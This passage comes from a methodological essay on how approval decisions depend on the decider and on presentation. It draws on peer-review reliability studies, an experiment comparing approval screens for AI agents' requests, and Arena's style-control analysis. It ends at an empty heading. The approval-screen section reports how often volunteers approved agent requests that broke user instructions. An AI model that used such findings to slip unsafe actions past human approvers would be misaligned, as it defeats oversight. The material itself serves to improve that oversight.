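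> 2 × [V(residual)/240 + V(decider × presentation)/40 + V(plan × presentation)/24]

The divisors are the numbers of decisions, deciders and plans behind each version. In the worked example, the residual variance is 0.1625 and each of the two interaction variances is 0.0025. That gives a standard error of 0.041, so a 95 percent interval would extend about 8 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect the example's 20-point gap between the plain and polished versions, but a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

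Rotation narrows the interval considerably. If each group of ten saw all 24 plans in a single version, the study would collect the same number of decisions, but differences in strictness between the groups would add to the error and widen the interval to more than 12 points either way.

| Design | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| One version per decider, 40 deciders | ±12 points |
| Rotated, 40 deciders | ±8 points |
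| Rotated, 160 deciders | ±5 points |
| Rotated, unlimited deciders | ±3 points |

The last row doesn't reach zero because the study still has only 24 plans, and polish helps some plans more than others. Judd and colleagues make the same point about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the number of stimuli is fixed, power levels off no matter how many participants are added.

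### Repeats

The experimenter can isolate occasion variation only if some deciders judge the same version of the same plan again. The experimenter could bring all 40 deciders back after a month and show each one 12 plans they judged before, mixed with 12 new ones. Six of the old plans would appear in the same version as before and six in a different one.

If a decider approves with probability p on every occasion, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the occasion variance. In the worked example, where that variance is 0.16, 32 percent of answers would change when deciders saw the same version again.

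If 38 percent of decisions would change when the plan came back in the other version, and 32 percent when it came back in the same version, the flip rate net of occasion variation is 6 percentage points. An experimenter who skipped the same-version repeats would probably have attributed all 38 points to the wording.

Forty deciders would provide only 240 pairs of answers of each kind, and the interval around the flip rate would extend more than 8 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,900 pairs of each kind, even if every pair were independent. Estimates of the plan × decider and three-way interactions would also be imprecise. Subtracting the occasion variance from the residual leaves 0.0025 for the two interactions together, but the occasion variance estimate has a standard error of about 0.015. A study of this size can show that occasion variation is large, but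 it can't measure these interactions.

A manager who remembers last month's answer may repeat it, which makes occasion variation look smaller than it is. A longer interval helps people forget, but it also leaves more time for an outage at the shop to change everyone's attitude to risk. Mixing new plans in with the old ones makes recognition harder without lengthening the interval.

### Sampling plans and wordings

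An experimenter who picks two vivid examples of a polished description may learn only about those two texts. Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973 that language researchers were testing samples of words and drawing conclusions about words in general, but their statistics allowed only for variation among people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same point about pictures, faces and other stimuli in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In their 2017 review, they warn that ignoring variation among stimuli produces far too many false positives and probably explains many failed replications.

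Plans should therefore come from a random sample of the requests the organisation receives, perhaps with extra sampling of rare but dangerous types. A sample of very similar plans would give a more precise result, but the conclusion would apply only to plans of that kind, as Judd and colleagues point out about stimuli in general.

Wordings need sampling as well. In the layout above, each plan has its own polished text, so 24 texts represent the polished style. One unlucky phrase therefore has little effect on the average, but the plan × presentation component will include the quirks of individual texts. Separating out those quirks would require a second polished text for each plan. Several people should write the texts, because otherwise "polished" may reflect one writer's habits. The experimenter should also choose among their drafts at random, since wordings picked because they won approval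 come from a different population.

### Plans of known quality

The components in the layout don't show whether deciders can tell sound plans from flawed ones. Each set of six plans could include three sound and three flawed plans to test this. People with full access to each plan should classify it before anyone writes the descriptions, because a persuasive description could mislead them just as it misleads the deciders.

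The flaw must be equally easy to find in all four versions. If only the plain version mentions the early deletion, the versions differ in their facts as well as their presentation. The experimenter can also build a sound and a flawed form of the same migration and show them to different deciders, much as Ji and colleagues made flawed variants of their research ideas. This keeps the effect of a migration's size or subject from being mistaken for the effect of its quality.

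With 12 sound and 12 flawed plans, each version gets 120 decisions on sound plans and 120 on flawed ones. Real requests probably contain far fewer flaws, and people who find a flaw in half the requests may become more suspicious than they would be at work. An analyst can reweight the results to a realistic proportion of flawed plans, but can't remove the extra suspicion. Including only one flawed plan among the 24 would be more realistic, but the whole study would then have only 40 decisions on a flawed plan, ten for each version, all about the same flaw.

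## How much depends on who decides?

The best measurements of how much an approval depends on the decider come from scientific peer review. Funders and conferences have sometimes sent the same proposal or paper to two separate groups of reviewers. Large archives of review scores also let researchers estimate the variance components without a second group.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a study in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company each set premiums for the same realistic summaries of risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The typical gap was 55 percent of the pair's average premium. For example, one underwriter might set a premium of $7,250 and another $12,750.

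The three authors distinguish three kinds of noise, which correspond closely to variance components.

| Kind of noise | What differs | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Some deciders are stricter than others in general | Decider |
| Pattern noise | Deciders disagree about which cases call for strictness | Plan × decider, and any lasting interaction with presentation |
| Occasion noise | The same decider would answer differently on another day | Occasion variation |

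They think pattern noise is usually the largest component. In most peer-review data, it can't be separated from occasion noise because each reviewer scores each paper only once.

The underwriters' 55 percent is a gap between people, not a share of variance. If the correct premiums ranged from $1,000 to $1 million, gaps of that size would hardly change which risks cost the most to insure. If they all lay between $9,000 and $11,000, the premium would depend more on the underwriter than on the risk. Estimating the decider's share of variance therefore requires measuring how much the cases differ as well as how much the people do.

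### Reviewing 150 grant proposals again

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) made such a comparison with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals in each of three fields and had new reviewers score them, about four per proposal. The average scores from the old and new reviewers correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. They concluded that the new scores would have reversed a quarter of the funding decisions, and that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

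Harnad objected in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985) that nobody had made a second set of funding decisions. Cole and colleagues counted a reversal whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. But NSF officials also read the reviewers' comments, and in some fields they consulted a panel, which the study did not repeat. The officials also did not choose from a pool in which exactly half the proposals deserved funding.

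Harnad also argued that the reversals added no information to the correlations, and a calculation supports this. If two sets of scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at between 0.60 and 0.66, about 27 to 30 percent of proposals will fall in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. The correlations follow from the spread of individual scores. In solid-state physics, the variance between proposals was about 24 and the variance among reviewers of the same proposal was about 49. The proposal therefore accounted for 33 percent of the variance in a single reviewer's score and 67 percent of the variance in an average of four reviewers' scores. With eight reviewers, this share would rise to about 80 percent and the reversals would fall to around 20 percent of proposals.

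Harnad squared the correlations and concluded that the two sets of reviewers shared only 36 to 44 percent of the variance. The squared correlation measures how well one set of averages predicts the other, but because both sets contain error, the correlation itself is a better estimate of the share of variance due to the proposals. By that measure, proposals accounted for 60 to 66 percent of the variance in the averages, somewhat more than the "half" that Cole and colleagues suggested.

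The new reviewers also scored about 7 percent lower on average. They knew their ratings would not affect funding, which may have made them harsher. Testing deciders on past requests could produce a similar shift.

### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often two separate committees disagree when making real decisions about the same papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 percent, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

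The committees in 2021 accepted 22.7 percent of the papers on average. If they had drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. The share of the yes-or-no variance that comes from the paper is

> 1 − observed disagreement/disagreement by chance

which gives about 35 percent for 2021 and 31 percent for 2014. The rest depends on which committee handled the paper and on chance within that committee. The 2021 figure is slightly flattering, because authors had withdrawn 118 of the papers after seeing the reviews, and the two copies of a withdrawn paper can't get different decisions. Among the other 764 papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent, and the paper's share is 31 percent.

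The scores were more consistent than the decisions because turning a score into a yes or no discards information, as in the worked example. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. In 2021, each would have accepted only about 15 percent of the papers the other rejected, mainly because acceptances were rarer than rejections.

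Decisions were less reliable when the committees were more selective. The two 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 papers to feature prominently at the conference, and only three papers were on both lists. By the same formula, the paper itself accounted for 8 percent of the variance in these choices.

Committees also flagged papers with possible ethical problems, a task closer to approving a risky action than judging scientific merit is. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common. Flagging papers at random would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags were not random. But a conference with only one set of committees would have missed 19 or 20 papers that the other set flagged.

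For 24 papers, one committee was unanimously in favour and the other unanimously against, so even a unanimous decision by one committee did not guarantee that the other would agree.

Authors knew about the experiment and did not always treat the two copies of their paper equally. In 50 cases, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. In those cases the two committees had different material to read, so some of the disagreement may come from the presentation rather than the deciders.

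### Estimating disagreement without a second committee

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the same kind of disagreement from ordinary public records. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Huang split the latent variance of the scores into a part shared by all reviewers of a paper and a remainder. The shared part, which counts as paper quality, accounted for between 38 percent (in 2021) and 58 percent (in 2017) of that variance. The records don't identify reviewers across papers, so differences in reviewers' severity are part of the remainder.

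Huang then simulated two committees for each paper, applied a decision rule fitted to the conference's real decisions, and counted how often the outcomes differed. To test the method, Huang matched the 2021 simulation's acceptance rate to that of the NeurIPS experiment and compared the results for papers that had not been withdrawn.

| Source of the 2021 figure | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Simulation with four reviewers | 21.9% |
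| Simulation with three reviewers | 24.0% |
| Simulation with four reviewers and chance in the final decision | 25.7% |
| NeurIPS experiment | 26.6% |

Four reviewers is the fairest comparison because that was the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021. With four, the simulated committees agreed more often than the real ones, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008). With three, the difference could have been chance. Adding randomness to the final decision nearly removed the difference for four reviewers, which suggests that identical scores do not always lead to identical decisions.

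Another likely cause is discussion. Reviewers at ICLR see each other's opinions before they finalize their scores, and Huang's method counts any resulting agreement as paper quality. A new committee would have its own discussion and might reach a different answer.

The 2014 NeurIPS data show a similar pattern. Cortes and Lawrence attributed 46 percent of the variance in individual scores to the paper, 9 percent to reviewers' general severity and the remaining 45 percent to individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. Averages of three reviewers' scores, corrected for severity, should then correlate at about 0.75 between committees, well above the observed 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee evidently had something in common that reviewers on the other committee did not share.

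When Huang set the paper's share to 70 percent, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5 percent, which the NeurIPS experiment clearly rules out. A share of 20 percent produced 25.6 percent disagreement, which fits the experiment well. If the two conferences are alike, the true share could therefore be a good deal lower than Huang's estimates but is unlikely to be much higher.

### Strict judges or different tastes?

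*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings on H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers. The 12,649 judges rated papers as good, very good or exceptional. The study fitted three models, each more detailed than the one before.

| Model | Judges | Papers and journals |
|---|---|---|
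| Papers and judges' severity | 26% | 18% |
| Journals added | 25% | 15% |
| Judges' weighting of attributes added | 61% | 7% |

Adding journal to the model split the papers' share of the variance in two, because papers in *Nature* or *Science* tended to get higher ratings. The judges' share barely changed, so strict judges were not simply people who read weaker journals.

The third model adds an estimate of pattern noise. Judges can attach tags to a paper, such as "New Finding", "Technical Advance" or "Good for Teaching". Ward and colleagues reduced the tags to six factors and estimated how much each factor raised or lowered each judge's ratings. Differences in how judges weighted the factors accounted for 49.5 percent of the variance, and differences in their severity accounted for 11.5 percent.

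One reason to doubt the 61 percent is that the same person rates the paper and chooses its tags. A judge who is excited by a paper may both rate it exceptional and tag it as a new finding because of that excitement. The tags would then describe the judge's reaction as well as the paper. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the tags among ratings, the share due to weighting fell to 0.6 percent. This shows that the connection between tags and ratings is real, but not that the tags describe the papers.

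The 61 percent also conflicts with Ward and colleagues' report that the whole model explains only 42 percent of the variance, since judges, papers and journals would together explain 68 percent. They may have added up the variances of the judges' weights without allowing for how much the tag factors themselves vary. If that is the whole explanation, severity would account for about 21 percent, weighting for 7 percent, and papers and journals for 13 percent. Judges would still explain about twice as much of the variance as papers, instead of nearly nine times as much.

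The papers' share is difficult to estimate because few papers have more than one rating. With 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers, at least three-quarters of the papers must have only one. A single high rating could mean that the paper is excellent or that this judge particularly liked it. The researchers repeated the analysis on about 76,000 ratings, using only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers. The shares for papers, journals and weighting hardly changed, while the share for severity fell. Some of the apparent differences in severity may also reflect what people choose to review, since a judge who recommends only outstanding papers will look lenient.

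Reviewers' strictness seems to matter much less when a funder assigns the applications and gives everyone the same criteria. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Removing each reviewer's general strictness or leniency from the scores reduced average disagreement by only about 1.5 percent, so training strict reviewers to be more generous would do little to reduce it.

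In the same study, reviewers account for 3.1 percent of the variance in the size of disagreements, not in the scores themselves. If half the reviewers always scored one point too high, the other half always scored one point too low, and each application went to one of each, every score would be one point from the application's average. Reviewers would then account for none of the variance in the size of disagreements, even though differences in their severity caused every disagreement. The 1.5 percent figure is better evidence that severity matters little.

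Even a small difference in how strict reviewers are can decide cases near a cutoff. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions.

### When everything under review is good

H1 Connect's scale starts at "good", and experts choose which papers to recommend. Poor papers rarely appear, so the rated papers vary less in quality. This restriction of range lowers the papers' share of the variance in ratings, even if the experts are no less consistent.

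Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, estimated how much of the variance in a single reviewer's score came from the grant application being reviewed. The share was 34 percent across all 2,076 applications in an NIH sample and 37 percent across 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). Both estimates fell to zero when the researchers kept only about the best two-thirds of the applications.

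Part of that fall comes from the method. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which makes the remaining averages look more alike than the applications really are. But restricting the range lowers reliability even without this problem. An earlier study of 25 funded NIH proposals, roughly the top 18 percent, had estimated reliability at zero, with a 95 percent interval up to 0.14. Other researchers cited it as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. If quality follows a normal distribution and the funder had picked the true top 18 percent, a reliability of 0.34 in the full pool would fall to about 0.10 among the winners. This is within the study's interval, so its result is compatible with a reliability of 0.34 in the full pool.

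Among the four funders in the Norwegian data, reviewers at the Foundation Dam disagreed by the smallest amounts, but their scores had the lowest reliability, at 0.18 for a single review. The applications there got such similar scores that small disagreements were enough to change their order.

The table compares the share of variance in scores that came from the work under review. The panel figures are for average scores, not final decisions.

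| Work under review | One reviewer | Panel average |
|---|---|---|
| NSF solid-state physics proposals (Harnad) | 33% | 67% |
| NIH proposals (Erosheva and colleagues) | 34% | 61% |
| AIBS proposals (Erosheva and colleagues) | 37% | 64% |
| Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 18–29% | 50–65% |
| NeurIPS 2014 papers (Cortes and Lawrence) | 46% | 55% |
| ICLR papers, latent scale (Huang) | 38–58% | – |
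| H1 Connect papers, simple model (Ward and colleagues) | 18% | – |

The pools differ too much for the table to show which organisation has the best reviewers. It does suggest that one reviewer's score usually depends less on the work than on other things, and that averaging several reviewers' scores helps considerably.

Changes in the pool can also look like changes in the reviewers. At ICLR, simulated disagreement between two-reviewer committees rose by 0.62 percentage points a year among papers that got a decision, while the proportion of papers withdrawn rose from zero to 25 percent. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year and could have been chance. An online shop that starts to filter out obviously bad migration requests should expect its plan share to fall, even if its managers read as carefully as before.

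Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation between scores and later citations among rejected NeurIPS papers, but not among accepted ones. Restriction of range may explain part of this pattern too, but the pattern is still mildly encouraging for approvals meant to stop bad plans.

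### Disagreement that a panel may want

Variation between deciders is noise only if it is unwanted, according to the definition Kahneman gives in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He told Evan Nesterak there that a team of people with different expertise should not all judge alike. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives medical diagnosis as the clear case of noise, because if two doctors disagree on a diagnosis, at least one is wrong.

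Some disagreements about approvals have a right answer, as disagreements about a diagnosis do. Two managers who disagree about whether a migration will lose customer records can't both be right. But they may both understand a plan perfectly and still disagree about whether a faster database is worth a 40-minute outage, because they care about different things.

Disagreement can also be useful when deciders know different things. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed, ten because of a security problem and ten because of a cost problem. A security engineer refuses the first ten and an accountant refuses the other ten. They disagree on 20 plans, slightly more than the 18 expected if each had refused ten at random. By the usual measures, their approvals would have no reliability, but requiring both approvals would stop all 20 flawed plans.

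Suppose two generalists each notice half of the flaws, independently. They disagree on only ten plans, so they look more reliable, but together they miss five flaws.

The engineer and the accountant are valuable only if both see every plan. If each request goes to whichever of them is free, half the flawed plans get through, and a plan's outcome depends on who happens to review it. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that thoughtful individual reviews of grant proposals can still produce an unstable process. Even when reviewers disagree for good reasons, an applicant can be rejected because of who was assigned the proposal.

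Expertise may even increase disagreement. In the Norwegian data, reviews by subject specialists differed about 15 percent more than other reviews did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more issues that informed people disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

The person in charge can also treat disagreement as a sign that a case needs more attention. Harnad notes that NSF officials tended to consult more reviewers when the first four disagreed strongly. Cortes and Lawrence add that if a committee is going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, which could shut out a whole type of paper.

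These arguments are much stronger for pattern noise than for level noise. A panel may want someone who knows about security and someone who knows about costs, but it rarely gains from a member who refuses more plans of every kind. If the organisation has a view on how much risk to accept, it can set the same threshold for everyone.

### Data that could separate error from legitimate difference

Scores alone can't show why two people disagreed. Asking the same people again would at least measure occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same question. This is the easiest kind of variation to call error because the person's knowledge and values haven't changed.

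As a further test, the organisation could use plans of known quality to compare how many more flaws it catches by adding a second decider with how many more it catches by having the first decider look again. The generalists in the example would gain as much from a second independent look as from a colleague. The engineer would gain nothing from looking again, but the accountant would catch all the flaws the engineer missed. A larger gain from a colleague suggests that the two deciders know different things, unless the colleague is simply better at the job or stricter with everything. Checking how often the colleague refuses sound plans would help to rule out strictness.

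Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs from the 2021 committees the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. In 48 percent of responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their decision, and in 7 percent they said the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed, which was clearly an error by the committee that missed it.

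The survey probably understates such errors. Chairs responded about only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and both committees responded about only 18. People may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. A stronger version would have someone outside both committees check each alleged flaw.

Identifying differences in values requires another kind of evidence. Before seeing any plans, managers could state how long an outage they would accept for a given saving, or how much they would pay to keep a backup for another week. If their answers predict their later disagreements, and they still endorse those answers after seeing the results, the disagreements probably reflect values. The tags in Ward and colleagues' study could serve a similar purpose if people other than the judges assigned them.

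Later outcomes can help measure a plan's quality when nobody knows it in advance, but they are often available only for approved plans. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* compares reviewers' disagreements with later citations for 227 successful applications out of 2,063. Such data can show whether a disputed project turned out well, but not how the rejected projects would have done. Cortes and Lawrence partly avoided this problem by tracing 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. A company has no outcomes for rejected migration plans unless it tests some of them on a copy of its records.

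## How much depends on how the plan is presented?

Researchers have large archives of review scores for studying deciders, but much less evidence about presentation. For approvals of AI agents' actions, most of that evidence comes from the November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Websites where people vote between AI answers supply far more data, but choosing the better of two answers differs from approving a plan.

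### Four approval screens

Each volunteer in the experiment used one of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, they judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Some of these were recognizable from the request alone, for example because it named a forbidden recipient. Others were wrong only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier, as with the invoice rows.

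The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranged the facts from the third. It highlighted the events that mattered for the pending action and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did not say that this was forbidden, so the volunteer still had to compare the effect with the instruction.

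| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time | Oversight information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 0.133 bits |
| Exact command | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 0.190 bits |
| Log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 0.244 bits |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 0.300 bits |

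The last column gives the mutual information between the decision and the safety of the request, calculated from the counts. With the conventional prompt, volunteers approved 176 of 240 requests (73.3 percent), so the decision has an entropy of 0.8366 bits. The entropy is 0.9928 bits among unsafe requests and 0.4138 among benign ones, an average of 0.7033. The mutual information is the difference between 0.8366 and this average, 0.133 bits, of which only about 0.003 is upward bias.

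These figures apply when half the requests are unsafe. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, the conventional prompt would yield 0.007 bits per decision and the ledger 0.014.

### More facts or better organisation?

Oversight information was 0.111 bits higher with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 0.055 bits higher with the ledger. Only the second gain is an effect of presentation, because the conventional prompt omitted the user's instruction and the file's history, which a careful reader would need. Adding those facts raised the maximum information a decision could convey. If a perfect reader could classify every request from the log, that maximum was 1 bit for both the log and the ledger, and the decisions of volunteers with the ledger conveyed less than a third of it.

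The benefit of more facts is fairly well established. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. The 95 percent interval is roughly 10 to 35 points if we treat all decisions as independent, and would be somewhat wider if we accounted for each volunteer making several decisions. The gain in bits is less certain, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, because volunteers with the log also refused a few more benign requests. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals could therefore come from more general caution.

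The evidence for better organisation is weaker. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the ledger group's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower than the log group's (interval −19.7 to 3.8). If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the probability that the ledger reduces unsafe approvals at all is about 91 percent. The gain of 0.055 bits has an interval from about −0.09 to 0.20, even under the optimistic assumption that decisions are independent. A study would need about 90 people per screen, instead of 20, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7.9 points.

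The other comparisons between the log and the ledger mostly point the same way. Volunteers with the ledger answered 81.7 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for the log, though this difference could also be chance. They decided about five seconds faster, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Both screens took more effort than the conventional prompt, with workload scores of 43 and 44 compared with 27. Someone who faces a hundred requests a day might not keep up that effort.

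The ledger did no better when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, but with so few cases, this could be chance too.

The counts also give a rough presentation share. Across all four screens, the safety of the request accounts for 27 percent of the variance on the yes-or-no scale, the screen for 2.1 percent, and the interaction between them for 0.9 percent. For the log and the ledger alone, the screen and its interaction with safety together account for about 0.4 percent. The ledger group approved a quarter fewer unsafe requests than the log group, and the presentation share would be this small even if that whole difference were real and important in practice.

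Chance differences between the groups of 20 people add error to every comparison. Hossain and colleagues say they assigned people to screens but don't say whether the assignment was random. They also did not register their analysis in advance. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and the high proportion of unsafe requests may have made them unusually suspicious.

All the consequence statements the volunteers read were correct. In a separate test, the software that generates them caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Nobody yet knows how people would respond to a ledger that leaves out the decisive fact, and they might trust it more than a plain log.

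### Splitting style from substance in votes

On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. A method called style control, introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds the style of the answers to the prediction:

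> log odds that answer A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

LMSYS calculates the style difference for length as (length A − length B)/(length A + length B), then normalises the result. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS treats headers, lists and bold text the same way.

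In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone. A language model labeled each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
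| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length has a far larger effect than anything else in the table. If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 28 percent higher odds of winning, which raises its chance in an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 percent. On the logit scale, the variance due to length is 0.249² = 0.062, less than 2 percent of the total when chance contributes 3.29. Even if all four features from 2024 always moved together, their share would be only about 3 percent.

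Small effects on individual votes can change a ranking when many AI models are nearly tied. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The 2025 version of style control lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7, whose tone was more subdued.

The effect of tone also depends on the question. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time before any adjustment, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think the negative answers do well because some users ask for insults, as in "Roast me", and prefer an answer that obliges. In those cases, the harsh tone is part of what the user asked for.

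A rival leaderboard with a different group of users showed similar patterns. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter (the rest includes ties). But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of chosen and rejected answers, reports that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answer people chose.

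Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but has changed the details. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that style had different effects on answers from AI models with web search, so in August 2025 the site went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard. In May 2026, it added two corrections for votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage an AI model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the chat. The preference for the left is an unusually clear presentation effect because an answer's position on the screen doesn't change its wording.

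### Why random assignment is stronger

Style control has the same weakness as an analysis of an ordinary approval log, because answers that differ in length usually differ in substance too. Suppose two AI models are equally good, and voters care only about whether an answer is complete. They choose a complete answer over an incomplete one 80 percent of the time, and choose at random when both answers are complete or both are incomplete. If 80 percent of long answers are complete but only 40 percent of short ones are, the long answer wins 62 percent of the time. The regression would then show a preference for length, even though voters don't care about length.

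If an experimenter instead padded randomly chosen answers without adding content, the padded answers would win half the time, and the experimenter would correctly conclude that length has no effect. Random assignment breaks the link between length and completeness, and between length and anything else nobody measured, whereas a regression can adjust only for what its data include. Giving each AI model its own strength in the regression helps adjust for average differences in quality, but the same model may write a longer answer when there is more to say.

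The adjustment can therefore remove substance along with style. In the example, an AI model that wrote more complete answers would lose part of its advantage because its answers were also longer. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

These estimates depend on which other variables are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042 when Chen, Chiang and colleagues left out length and formatting. Adding a measure of completeness might shrink the coefficient for length just as much.

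In Scale AI's regression, which also includes loading time, people preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. For example, an AI model may give better answers when it spends longer on them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding random delays to finished answers.

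Measuring the substance directly would also help. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts the checkable claims from each answer, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average is rated more accurate. Across AI models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and popularity with voters. An analyst could add the difference in accuracy to the style regression and see how far the coefficient for length falls. The regression would still omit completeness and relevance, since an answer consisting of one true but useless sentence would get a perfect accuracy score.

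None of these regressions includes a term for the individual voter. They estimate the average effect of style, so they can't show whether voters differ in how much they like long answers. The same method would miss the decider × presentation interaction in approvals.

### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows what the regressions leave uncertain. It used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with replies that all said they were. A language model rewrote each reply to sound more receptive, for example by acknowledging the person's point of view, without changing the verdict. The replies stayed about the same length, with human-written ones growing by 6.5 words on average and AI-written ones shrinking by 0.6.

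Each of the 200 participants saw five pairs of replies, each showing an original and its rewrite side by side in random order. For human-written replies, the rewrite scored 1.50 points higher on a seven-point quality scale, with a 95 percent interval from 1.33 to 1.67. For replies by AI models, it scored only 0.13 points higher, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The size of the change in tone doesn't explain the gap, because rewriting made both kinds of reply much more receptive by the researchers' measure, by 2.7 standard deviations for human replies and 2.2 for AI replies. The AI replies were probably polite enough already. Some of the human replies were little more than a harsh verdict, and the rewrites may have made those more useful as well as kinder.

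The effect of the rewriting depended heavily on the original text, which is the same kind of result as a plan × presentation interaction. The average of about 0.8 points would describe neither kind of reply. Isley and colleagues also chose only replies whose rewrites were at least one standard deviation more receptive, and they showed both versions at once, which makes a difference in tone easy to notice. A manager usually sees only one description of a migration and has to decide whether the migration should go ahead, not how good the description is.

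### A pilot with AI planners

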